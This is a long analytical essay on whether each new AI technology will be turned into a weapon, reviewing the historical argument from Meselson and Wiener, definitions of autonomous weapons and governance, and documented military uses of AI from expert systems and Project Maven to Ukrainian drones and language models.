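# Will each new AI technology be turned into a weapon? The argument, its critics and the case for early governance

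## What does the claim say?

People have long warned that every major technology eventually becomes a weapon. Scientists, campaigners and commentators who apply this warning to artificial intelligence (AI) usually add that armies and attackers already use AI, that a later version could kill on a catastrophic scale, and that governments should write rules for it while they still can. In 2000 the biologist Matthew Meselson asked whether biotechnology would be turned into a weapon, as earlier technologies had been. In 2015 AI and robotics researchers argued against autonomous weapons in an open letter. By 2026 the argument appeared regularly in opinion columns.

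It has five steps, which its supporters tend to run together:

1. People have turned major technologies to hostile use.
2. They have done the same with each generation of AI.
3. Competition between states, and between companies, makes it hard for any one of them to refuse.
4. Later generations of AI could cause a catastrophe.
5. Rules that come late fail, so governments and companies should make them early.

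Nearly all of the argument appears in a single press article, Modern Ghana's *Humanity Has Seen This Pattern Before. It Ends in Blood*, by Emmanuel Ezeoka, founder of the World Organisation for Human Advancement. Ezeoka begins with drones, which photographers once used to film weddings and which now kill people in every major war. He argues that nuclear technology, the internet and social media followed the same course, in which "the creative applications come first, the destructive ones follow", and rules come decades later, if at all. He thinks AI is still in its creative phase but is more dangerous than earlier technologies, because building it requires nothing as scarce as the fissile material in a nuclear bomb. He therefore calls for a binding treaty like the one against the spread of nuclear weapons, a worldwide moratorium on weapons that can decide to kill without meaningful human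 oversight, and a real role for every region in writing the rules.

### Facts, a forecast and a recommendation

The claims about the history of technology, and of AI in particular, are factual. Historians can check them once someone defines "major technology" and "hostile use". The claim about competition is also factual, but it concerns motives, which are harder to establish. A government that builds a weapon may fear a rival's version or may simply want the weapon. The claim about catastrophe is a forecast. The last step combines a factual claim, that late rules fail, with a recommendation to make rules early. The failure of late rules would not by itself justify early ones, because those might fail too.

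Small differences in wording change how much evidence the historical claim needs. Huber (2026), in *Before We Build AI Gods, We Need AI Rules*, writes that "nearly every powerful invention can also be weaponized". This is easy to accept because it concerns only what people could do. Ezeoka says that people have in fact weaponized every sufficiently powerful tool, so a single exception would refute him. He also says that peaceful uses come first, which is wrong for one of his own examples, since the United States dropped atomic bombs in 1945, years before any reactor supplied a power grid. The argument doesn't depend on the peaceful phase or the word "every", because if people have turned most major technologies to hostile use, that is reason enough to expect the same of AI.

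The claim is no reason to expect a catastrophe, though. We would need separate evidence to forecast the death toll, because even a perfect record of hostile use, from bronze to the drone, would be a reason to expect AI weapons but almost no guide to how many people they will kill.

Competition is the awkward step in the argument because it counts both for and against the remedy. Kritski and Almeida (2026) observe in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that Washington and Beijing both recognise the risks of advanced AI, but each worries that restraint would give the other an advantage. If they are right, asking either country to hold back alone is close to hopeless, and an agreement that binds both looks more attractive. But the same rivalry makes such an agreement hard to reach. Ezeoka mentions competition only as an objection to his proposals, and he answers that governments choose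 to leave AI ungoverned. That answer may be fair to the great powers acting together, but it is less fair to any one of them.

### Three senses of "weaponised"

"Weaponised" can mean at least three things, which differ greatly in seriousness. The weakest sense is *military use*, in which armed forces use a technology for any purpose, including logistics. *Attack use* is narrower and means that the technology helps to choose or strike a target, or to carry out a cyberattack. The strongest sense is *mass-harm use*, in which the technology makes killing or destruction possible on a very large scale.

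A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. If a supply clerk uses one to sort orders for spare parts, that is military use. Such uses already exist. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes GAMECHANGER, a language-model tool that US Defense Department staff use to search the department's policies, and Ask Sage, a platform that offers them help with purchasing and compliance. If an intelligence officer gives the clerk's model intercepted messages and asks it which buildings to hit, that is attack use, even if a person approves every strike. In a third case, a handful of people without training use the model to make and spread a lethal pathogen.

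Whether that last case is mass-harm use depends on what the group could have done without the model. Researchers use the term *uplift* for how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available. If textbooks and a search engine would have served the group just as well, the model did not make the mass killing possible, even though the group used it.

Whether people have weaponised language models depends on what "weaponised" means. If it means military use, they clearly have, but this shows little because armies also use ordinary software such as spreadsheets. If it means use in attacks, the answer depends on evidence about particular systems and operations. If it means use to cause mass harm, the claim needs an example, and Ezeoka does not give one. Writers who make this kind of argument risk collecting evidence for the weak sense and drawing a conclusion about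 the strong one.

The borders between these categories are somewhat blurred. MetaConstellation, a product of the software company Palantir, merges data from satellites, radar and social media and picks out vehicles and buildings. Wood and colleagues class it as intelligence processing, but they add that its alerts and recommendations could make it a core contributor to strikes. It would then have moved from general military use to attack use without any change to the software.

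### What counts as AI, and as an autonomous weapon

"AI" is a loose term. Wood and colleagues would like to drop it from debate as far as possible, and they quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who calls AI "a general-purpose enabling technology, like electricity, computers, or the internal combustion engine". A *general-purpose technology* is one that people use across the whole economy. A *dual-use technology* serves both peaceful and hostile purposes, but it need not be general-purpose. For example, a centrifuge that enriches uranium can supply a power station or a bomb, but few businesses need one. Because AI is both general-purpose and dual-use, the claim about military use follows almost automatically, since a tool that every office adopts will also reach the army's offices. AI is also harder to restrict than centrifuges for the same reason.

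In the second step, a *generation of AI* means a family of methods that opened new uses. Examples include expert systems (which apply rules written by specialists), image recognition, language models and agents (which carry out tasks of several steps on their own). These families overlap in time and often within one product; MetaConstellation uses both image analysis and language processing. It is also uncertain what counts as AI. Wood and colleagues adopt a definition from the philosopher Luciano Floridi that includes learning from data. Expert systems do not learn from data, but most histories of the field count them as AI.

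They make a good case for precision. A facial-recognition system may mistake one person for another because of how they look. A program that analyses intercepted Russian speech may instead mistake harmless dialect for a threat. Evidence against one is not evidence against the other, and the claim that people have weaponised "each generation" needs evidence for each generation.

A *decision-support system* is software that proposes targets or plans for a person to approve. Armed forces have had such systems since the 1970s, according to Wood and colleagues. Early ones followed elaborate decision trees, later ones learn patterns from data, and vendors now offer language models to write the briefings. The person who approves is supposed to be the safeguard, but Wood and colleagues doubt that this always works, because people tend to defer to a machine's advice and the way a screen presents a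 recommendation can influence the decision.

An *autonomous weapon system* needs no such approval. The US Defense Department defines it as a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes this definition as the most commonly cited. According to Anews, a Turkish broadcaster, the person who switches the weapon on may therefore not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. The definition excludes many armed drones, because a remote human pilot picks the target, but includes some weapons that contain no AI. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that it covers missile interceptors, radar-homing missiles and even landmines, so by this definition armies have had autonomous weapons for decades.

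Other definitions give different answers. Britain's defence ministry until recently reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to announce that it had none. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose the wording so that it could make this announcement. In September 2026 a group of government experts at the United Nations settled on a working description of *lethal* autonomous weapons. It is close to the American definition but adds that the weapon can attack in a way that results in loss of life. The main sentence of the CCW GGE (2025) draft, from the previous December, had no such condition. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the talks, the group's chair explains that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguishes between a particular formation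 that the attackers have selected themselves and a whole class of targets, such as all tanks, from which the machine selects. A weapon that selects targets from a class still meets the description. Lundgren and Wood still find the wording too broad, because a system built only to shoot down missiles can kill people with falling debris.

Some weapons are hard to classify as autonomous or not. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a module that keeps a drone on course for its target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. The answer here depends on whether the pilot selected the target before the link failed or the software selected it afterwards. This distinction matters less to the argument about weaponised AI than the diplomatic effort might suggest, because software that proposes a target and AI that strikes one are both attack uses.

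### What "governance" can mean

People who call for governance may mean any of several instruments. A *treaty* binds the states that join it and usually needs *verification*, a way for the parties to check that the others comply. The main forum for a treaty on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, which already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It decides by consensus. The experts' text of September 2026 is not binding, and according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

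*National law* and government directives bind only those under one government's authority, though a government can adopt them without waiting for its rivals. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 works like a national law across its member states but exempts systems that serve only military purposes. *Export controls* limit which goods may leave a country and who may receive them; the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are the best-known case in AI. A *company policy* sets terms for a firm's own customers. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) recounts the public dispute between the US Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked that the military not use its model Claude for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance.

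International humanitarian law already requires every attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions, whatever the weapon, so Ezeoka overstates the problem in writing that engineers are building the weapons of the next era without any frameworks at all. States disagree about whether this law is enough.

*Early governance* means rules that come before a technology is in wide use or before anyone has settled its military value. In 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross warned in *Preserving human control over the use of force* that the time left to control autonomous weapons "before they are in widespread use" was shrinking fast. If landmines count as autonomous weapons, that time ran out long ago. The warning makes sense only for newer weapons that rely on AI, so whether a rule would be early also depends on how autonomous weapons are defined.

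### Who disagrees, and with which step

Many people accept only part of the argument. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, opens with the point that AI weapons are killing people now, whether or not the predictions of doomsday come true. Someone can accept that point and still think the predictions empty. A columnist in The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) finds AI dangerous and wants governments to try to regulate it, but expects the attempt to fail. By contrast, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) bases its case on a comparison with nuclear weapons, arguing that advances in military AI carry risks of the same order.

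Outright critics fall into four camps. Some doubt the history, saying that the usual examples leave out technologies that armies tried and dropped, or never much wanted. Others doubt the danger, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. A third group denies that military AI is wrong, since a more accurate weapon might spare civilians. The fourth group objects to the remedy. Critics such as Frost (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that China and Russia will not slow down for Western worries, so unilateral restraint would bring a strategic disadvantage and no benefit. This is a strong objection to a country disarming alone, but it works against a treaty only if the parties could not verify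 that their rivals were complying.

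## Does history show that every major technology becomes a weapon?

Matthew Meselson made the historical claim in August 2000 at a Pugwash conference, one of a series at which scientists have discussed arms control since 1957. He put it more carefully than most people who have repeated it. In *The Problem of Biological Weapons*, Meselson (2001) observed that people had intensively exploited six major technologies for hostile purposes as well as peaceful ones: metallurgy, explosives, internal combustion, aviation, electronics and nuclear energy. He asked, "Must this also happen with biotechnology"?

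Meselson thought biotechnology need not become a weapon. He was answering Steven Rose, a US Navy commander whose prize-winning 1989 article had assumed it would. Meselson noted that states had known how to make devastating biological weapons for decades, yet the only use he could find was by the Japanese army in Manchuria. Armies had used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War but only rarely in the hundreds of conflicts since. People seemed to venerate weapons that "bludgeon, cut, or blast" and to revile disease and poison. Meselson used his list of six technologies to show what was at stake and to argue for prevention, and he gave much of the paper to treaties, inspections and a proposed criminal law that might "reverse the usual course of things".

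Meselson (2002), in *Bioterror*, softened the claim to "virtually every major technology" and asked his question again. Two years later the World Health Organization was less cautious, writing "every major new technology of the past" in a passage that Tucker (2010) quotes in *Double-Edged Innovations*, though it too called for prevention. The National Academies' *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006) stated the pattern without qualification. Where Meselson had asked a question, it reported that many experts thought it naive to expect biology to escape the pattern.

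### Wiener and Joy

The worry is older than Meselson's list. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised it in *A Scientist Rebels*, a letter printed in the *Atlantic Monthly* in January 1947. A researcher at an aircraft company had asked him for a paper he wrote during the war that would help with guided missiles. Wiener (1947) refused, arguing that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, spreading information about a weapon made it "practically certain that that weapon will be used".

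Wiener was writing about weapons, not technology in general, and he was only partly right even about weapons. Armies have fired guided missiles in many wars. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs by 1955, but nobody has used one in war.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves and because a small group would need only knowledge, not rare materials or large plants, to misuse them (Joy, 2000). He wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, and his model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, replied that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight (Kurzweil, 2000). Kurzweil was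 addressing whether the technologies would arrive, which is a separate question from whether people would turn them into weapons.

Joy thought that "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, would quite likely become possible within 20 years, but they did not. This is a problem for arguments based on a list of major technologies, because such a list leaves out feared technologies that never arrived.

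### Choosing the list

Meselson did not explain how he chose his six technologies. He didn't need to, because he was giving examples rather than calculating odds. But a forecast based on his list could be skewed by how he chose them, since some technologies became major partly because armies paid for them.

A critic might also cite vaccination, anaesthesia and the contraceptive pill as counterexamples. Whether they are depends on what "weaponised" means. If any military use counts, vaccination and anaesthesia have been weaponised, because armies vaccinate recruits and anaesthetise the wounded. Vaccination and the pill do look like real exceptions if the word means use as a means of attack. Anaesthesia is a less clear exception in that sense, because Israel used fentanyl, an opiate anaesthetic, as an assassination weapon, according to Tucker's volume. But if one poisoning is enough, hardly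 any technology will be an exception. Tucker notes that even a hammer can be a murder weapon, so he limits his study to technologies whose misuse would do more harm than existing ones can.

"Intensively exploited" for "hostile purposes" is a stricter test, which clearly excludes uses such as running an army's warehouses, but it is hard to apply consistently. If building an arsenal is enough, biotechnology already met the test when Meselson spoke, because Soviet scientists had used genetic engineering in the 1980s to make germs more virulent and more resistant to antibiotics. If only repeated use in war is enough, it is doubtful that nuclear energy meets the test, since the two bombs were dropped within one week of 1945. Meselson seems to accept an arsenal as enough for nuclear energy but to require repeated use in war for biology.

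### Weapons that came first

Some technologies had military uses before peaceful ones, so the phrase "turned into a weapon" gets their history backwards. Nuclear energy was used in bombs before power plants, and long-range rockets were weapons before they launched satellites. Triclot, in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, calls cybernetics "a by-product of the Second World War". Wiener spent part of that war working on a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. The internet, which Ezeoka cites as a creative technology that later went bad, grew out of a network that the US Defense Department funded. Joy once worked for the department's research agency, connecting a version of the Unix operating system to the network.

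Joy goes too far the other way when he describes nuclear, biological and chemical technologies as largely military and developed in government laboratories. That description fits the atomic bomb, but germ weapons depended on methods that Robert Koch and Louis Pasteur developed to study disease, and one family of nerve agents began as a pesticide.

Technology moves from military to civilian use as well as the other way. In 1944 the United States built a plant in Indiana to fill anthrax bombs. The war ended before the plant had made any, and the government leased it to industry, which produced antibiotics there.

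These cases are quite good evidence that governments look for weapons wherever science seems to offer them, which is the version of the argument that matters for AI. They weaken the version that says peaceful inventions tend to become weapons, because they provide no evidence for it. They also mean that a technology may have no early period free of military interest in which to write rules for it.

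### Building and using

That Indiana plant shows how far a state can go without using a weapon. It had twelve 20,000-gallon fermentors. Meselson first gave its capacity as 500,000 anthrax bombs a month, but a year later he gave it as at least a million. In March 1944 Winston Churchill ordered half a million bombs, which he called a first instalment. In the 1950s American planners prepared anthrax bombs for Soviet cities. To work out how many they would need, they secretly released harmless aerosols 173 times in Minneapolis, St. Louis and Winnipeg. President Nixon gave up the whole programme in 1969.

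Abhorrence was one reason nobody used these weapons, but they were also unreliable. To plan an attack, the Air Force had to know how many anthrax spores would infect a person. One set of experiments, on 1,236 monkeys, found that 4,100 spores would infect half of them. Others gave figures from 2,500 to 45,000, and no one could be sure that results in monkeys applied to people. The Air Force eventually gave up anthrax as a lethal agent because of this uncertainty and because the spores might contaminate the ground for years. Doctors could measure the infectious dose of its replacement, the bacterium that causes tularemia, in human volunteers, so unreliability can't be the whole explanation. A further reason, for Nixon's officials, was that the United States was creating threats to itself by pioneering a cheap weapon that weaker states could copy.

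If countries gave up biological weapons partly because the weapons were clumsy, better biotechnology could weaken that restraint. The Soviet Union believed the American renunciation was a hoax and expanded its own programme, in breach of the treaty that both countries had joined. Although it never used the resulting weapons in war, spores from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people in 1979.

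The gap between building a weapon and using it is even wider for nuclear weapons. Several states have together built tens of thousands of them, but none has detonated one in war since Nagasaki. Nuclear states would say they use the weapons for deterrence, and in one sense they do, because a threat can change what an enemy does, but deterrence is still very different from nuclear war.

### What six cases are worth

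Suppose we set these doubts aside and accept that all six technologies on the list became means of attack. How confident should we be about a seventh? The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a formula for this kind of problem, the *rule of succession*. If *s* cases out of *n* have followed a pattern, the probability that the next one will follow it is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Six out of six gives 7/8, or about 88%. That is high, though short of certainty. For the next five technologies *all* to follow, we multiply the successive probabilities, each a little higher than the one before because every success adds to the evidence:

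7/8 × 8/9 × 9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 = 7/12, or about 58%.

The probability that all of the next twenty technologies become weapons is 7/27, about 26%, and it falls towards zero as the number of technologies grows. So a person can expect the next technology to become a weapon and still reject the claim that every one will.

Suppose the critic adds two major technologies that nobody turned into means of attack, such as vaccination and the contraceptive pill. The record is then six out of eight, which gives a probability of 7/10 that the next technology will follow the pattern. The probability that all of the next five will follow it falls to 3/13, about 23%. The two exceptions therefore weaken the prediction about one technology much less than the prediction about all five.

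The formula assumes a *uniform prior*, which means that before looking at any cases, we treat every possible long-run share of weaponised technologies, from none to all, as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record, so six out of six gives less than 100%, and no cases at all gives one half. Someone who already knew how eagerly governments look for weapons would start with a higher estimate, and six cases are too few to make the choice of starting point unimportant.

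The formula also assumes that the cases are independent once we fix that long-run share, but these six are linked. Military aircraft were made of metal, ran on internal combustion engines and dropped explosives. The same few governments developed electronics and nuclear physics together while fighting the same world war. This lowers the probability for the next technology only modestly, to 4/5 if the six amount to three separate cases and to 3/4 if they amount to two. Biased selection would be a much bigger problem, because a person who looks only for technologies that became weapons will find six out of six whatever the true share is.

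The same arithmetic also weakens the case for taking comfort from past restraint. Nuclear weapons have gone unused in war for 81 years. If we treat each year as a case, which is even more questionable than treating each technology as one, the chance of another 50 years without their use is 82/132, or about 62%. I would not want anyone to plan on either number, because a short record supports only a loose forecast, whether gloomy or hopeful.

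### Choice, and the one willing actor

Some historians object to counting cases at all. They say it makes weapons look like a natural product of technology, when people and institutions have to choose to make them. They reject *technological determinism*, the view that a technology's own properties settle how people will use it.

Michael Tu makes the case in a chapter of Tucker's volume, with two examples from the Cold War. After 1945 Porton Down, the British chemical weapons laboratory, was short of money and asked chemical companies to report any very poisonous compounds they found. It described the work as defensive and devised a system to protect trade secrets. Many firms still held back because they had nothing to gain from chemicals too toxic to sell. The one useful lead was Amiton, a pesticide that had proved too dangerous for farms. Within months Porton had recast it as VG, the first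 of the V-series nerve agents. Amiton was equally poisonous before then, and it became a weapon only because officials were looking for one.

Tu's other example is LSD. The CIA learned of psychiatric experiments with the drug and spent years trying to make it a tool of mind control, partly by testing it on people who did not know they were taking it. It gave up when it recognised the drug was unreliable.

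Tu is right that nothing happened automatically, but his examples give little reason to expect that people will choose differently. In both, a government agency wanted a weapon and found people to help. Most firms were reluctant to help Porton, but this made no difference because one compound was enough.

The natural reply to the objection is that the claim requires only one willing actor, even if technology isn't destiny. Wiener half conceded this when he admitted that the engineer could get the paper elsewhere and that his own protest was only "pro forma". Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the socialist paper *Labor Action*, called Wiener's refusal honourable but "of limited utility".

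The reply is strong support for the claim that somebody will try to make a weapon, but weaker support for the claim that they will succeed. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had the will, trained scientists and a great deal of money. It grew a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax, failed to produce botulinum toxin, and killed 19 people in two attacks with the nerve agent sarin, far fewer than it intended. Apartheid South Africa tried and failed to develop weapons that would kill only non-white people.

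One actor building a weapon does not mean that a technology has been intensively exploited. Meselson expected the future of biological weapons to depend less on cults and lone misanthropes than on what the major powers did. Joy expected that knowledge alone would become enough to build a weapon. They disagree about how much skill, money and material a weapon will require. The less it requires, the more a single willing actor matters.

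### How much of the pattern survives

Almost every major technology has had some military use, but this shows little, since armies also use spreadsheets. The pattern is still strong if we count only use in attacks. All six of Meselson's technologies have been used that way, and even if we add two exceptions, the next one is more likely than not to follow.

The record of mass-harm use is much thinner. Of the six, only nuclear energy clearly made killing on a very large scale possible by itself. Laplace's rule then gives the next technology a 1/4 chance of doing the same. If we also count explosives and aviation, which together made it possible to destroy cities from the air, the chance rises to 1/2. Because the estimate doubles depending on how we classify two cases, history can't settle whether AI will belong with nuclear energy or with the internal combustion engine. That depends on what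 AI systems can do and who can get them.

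## Which AI technologies have been used as weapons so far?

Armed forces have adopted all five generations of AI considered here: expert systems, image recognition, reinforcement learning, language models and agents. Far fewer have clearly played a part in attacks. The evidence of their role ranges from an American official's description of particular air strikes to one company's account of what its customers did.

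### Expert systems and planners

An expert system stores specialists' rules in the form "if this, then that" and chains them together to reach a conclusion. A planning program starts from a goal and searches for a series of steps that will reach it with the time and supplies available.

Businesses took up expert systems around 1980, when the computer maker Digital Equipment began using one called XCON to check customers' orders. The American military soon followed. On 28 October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, issued *Strategic Computing*, a plan expected to cost about $600 million over its first five years. Its planners complained that military computers could not cope with surprise. In a recent war, four aircraft had approached a radar together and then split in four directions. The radar's computer kept aiming at the middle of the group until it lost all four, and engineers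 needed several days to fix the program.

DARPA's planners chose to develop a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an assistant for the Air Force's fighter pilots, and a battle-management system for the Navy's aircraft-carrier groups. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the systems as intended to appeal to the services. The planners also imagined "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that would scout and attack over long distances. DARPA spent more than $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks, but the self-driving vehicle was never used in war.

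The United States used a transport planning program in the Gulf War. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States had to move an army to Saudi Arabia, and its planners kept the details of who and what had to move in large, awkward databases. Changing one of these plans often took longer than the crisis it was meant for. The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) let planners edit the database on a screen, simulate the move and try again, which cut a cycle of simulation and correction from days to minutes. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack developed DART intensively in the autumn of 1990, and two American commands used it that winter, according to their *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (1992).

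This is well-documented military use but not use as a weapon, because DART was used to move equipment and chose no targets. It is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from AI. Berliner and colleagues write that the older systems lacked modern workstations, open standards, graphical screens and faster response, all of which any good software firm could have supplied in 1990.

The most famous claim about DART is that it repaid 30 years of DARPA's spending on AI within months. Hedberg (2002) attributes it to Victor Reis, who was DARPA's director at the time and so not a neutral judge. DART was also only one of the systems used in the deployment. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* describes another, ADANS, which scheduled aircraft and crews for an airlift that had flown more than 25,000 missions by August 1991.

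### Image recognition and Project Maven

An image-recognition network learns from many labelled pictures, adjusting millions of internal numbers until its labels are mostly right. It can then label the same kinds of object in new pictures. The breakthrough came in 2012, when AlexNet, a network built at the University of Toronto, won a picture-labelling contest by a wide margin.

The Pentagon set up Project Maven to help analysts with drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. The deputy secretary of defense created the project's team in a memo of 26 April 2017, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), and told it to supply software that detected and classified objects and raised alerts. The project began with 38 classes of object.

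As Allen (2017) recounted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a problem where lives were not at stake and occasional failures would do little harm. Counting things in drone footage seemed to fit that description. Even a team working around the clock could not watch all the video from a single drone, and the analysts typed their counts into spreadsheets. Maven's staff had people label more than 150,000 images, built their own computing clusters because the Pentagon had none that were suitable, and gave analysts early versions to criticise. The first algorithms reached analysts supporting real missions in early December 2017, just over six months after the project started.

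Allen admired the project and thought counting cars was harmless enough, but he wrote that drone video can also help decide whether a person is taking part in the fighting and may lawfully be attacked.

In September 2021 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, said that his service had for the first time used AI in "a live operational kill chain". The military uses "kill chain" to mean the steps from finding a target to striking it. Kendall's statement suggests that AI was used in an attack, though Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI Algorithms Deployed in Kill Chain Target Recognition* reports that he gave no details of the mission and that his spokesman described the software more mildly, as an aid to intelligence staff.

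The uncertainty ended in February 2024, when Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Bloomberg that algorithms developed under Maven had helped narrow down targets for the 2 February strikes in Iraq and Syria (*US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*). The command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reported striking more than 85 targets with more than 125 precision munitions that night (CENTCOM, 2024). Airwars, which investigates civilian harm from air strikes, calls Moore's statement the American military's first of this kind about individual strikes.

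Moore also described the limits. Maven helped to find possible targets, but people verified them and released the weapons. When Central Command tried software that recommended an order of attack or the best weapon for a target, the software "frequently fell short" of human planners. Central Command had practised with Maven for a year and began using it in operations after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Helping to find targets is still a use in attacks, so a project picked to avoid life-and-death decisions had become part of them in about six years, with its basic method unchanged.

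### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, some drones carry image recognition software, such as the TAF Drones module, that takes over when jamming cuts the link to the pilot, often in the last part of the flight. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in *Without GPS and constant communication*, published by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, that the drone compares its camera image with stored examples and adjusts its motors or control surfaces to fly at the object that matches.

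The best-known figures come from Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. In *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, she wrote that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. She also reported that software now recognised targets at about 1 km in combat, up from 300 metres. According to Breaking Defense's (2025) account of her work, developers had retrained publicly available AI models on footage from the front.

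Bondar summarised the gain in accuracy as three- to fourfold, which is about right for a rise from 20%, the top of her starting range, to between 70% and 80%. A rise from 10% would be at least sevenfold. Such a wide range suggests that the figures are rough estimates from units and manufacturers rather than the results of a controlled comparison. But even the lower estimate would be a large change and would explain why both sides want the software.

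Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield. An expert told UNN that the operator guides the drone to the right area, and the drone then searches for the target and identifies it. This gives the drone a larger role than it has when a pilot picks a particular truck and the software only tracks it. The same expert thought full autonomy would be dangerous on long flights, because an error on the way could send the drone towards friendly troops or civilians.

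Evidence about Russia is thinner. In December 2026 the analyst Rob Lee told the BBC, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), that Russia was striking Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv with AI-equipped drones whose target recognition still made many errors. A Ukrainian air-defence commander told reporters that Russia had fitted machine vision to its jet-powered Geran-4 drones. He also suspected that Russia used AI to plan raids, but he found the extent of its AI use hard to judge, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*. Ukraine is also using machine vision against drones, and its air force says that automated gun turrets have made their first interceptions.

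### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Campaigners sometimes date the first autonomous attack on people earlier, to the spring of 2020 in Libya. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo, reported that forces allied to the government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar, and that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down the retreating convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. The panel added that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

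The panel's text supports much less than the newspaper reports around the world that a killer robot had gone into action. Its "or" leaves open which weapon hit which convoy. The Kargu-2 can also be flown by a pilot, so even one programmed to attack without a link to an operator may have been piloted that day. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, notes that the experts did not say for certain that such a system had killed anyone. In Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, the manufacturer denies that the drone can strike autonomously at all.

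A press account reprinted in the ICRC's casebook says the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from these weapons. In the panel's report, the casualties are Pantsir S-1 anti-aircraft systems, not people. The sources the panel listed for that part of the text range from confidential military contacts to think-tank papers and social media commentary. The Kargu-2 was probably in Libya, but it remains unproven that it selected a human target there by itself, so the case should not carry much weight.

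### Reinforcement learning in the cockpit

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually learns to favour the actions that score well. It can practise millions of times in a simulator, which is how DeepMind's AlphaGo became good enough at the board game Go to beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

In August 2020, DARPA held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in which AI programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. The winning program, built by a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot in all five of their simulated fights. The result was less decisive than the 5–0 score, because the simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which no radar can do, and the program often used head-on gun attacks that pilots avoid in training because the aircraft might collide.

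Flight tests soon followed. On 15 December 2020 a U-2 spy plane became the first military aircraft to fly with an AI copilot, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI algorithm*. The program, derived from DeepMind's game-playing software, operated the radar and looked for missile launchers in a mock mission while a human pilot flew the plane. In December 2022 AI programs began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in September 2023 one of them manoeuvred against a crewed F-16 in a practice dogfight. The X-62A carried safety pilots throughout.

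No public evidence shows a program of this kind fighting a real enemy, so the generation has so far reached only military use, mostly as an experiment. This count excludes attacks made with language models and agents, to avoid counting the same attack twice. A critic could fairly object that those attacks belong in this generation too, because companies now use reinforcement learning to finish training their language models and agents.

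### Language models in Venezuela and Iran

A language model learns by predicting the next word, and its makers then train it to follow instructions. It can summarise, compare and draft documents in seconds, but it can also state falsehoods fluently.

The American military began with office work, and Defense Department staff were already using GAMECHANGER by early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In May 2023 Scale AI announced that it had put language models on a classified Army network, and in November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir said they would supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. These announcements show that the models were available but give little detail about what officers used them for.

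The first reported use in a combat operation came on 3 January 2026, when American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The following month, the *Wall Street Journal* cited unnamed people as saying that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir's software. Anthropic would not confirm this, and the report did not establish what the model had done. It could have picked out a building to raid, which would be attack use, or summarised local news for a planner, which would not.

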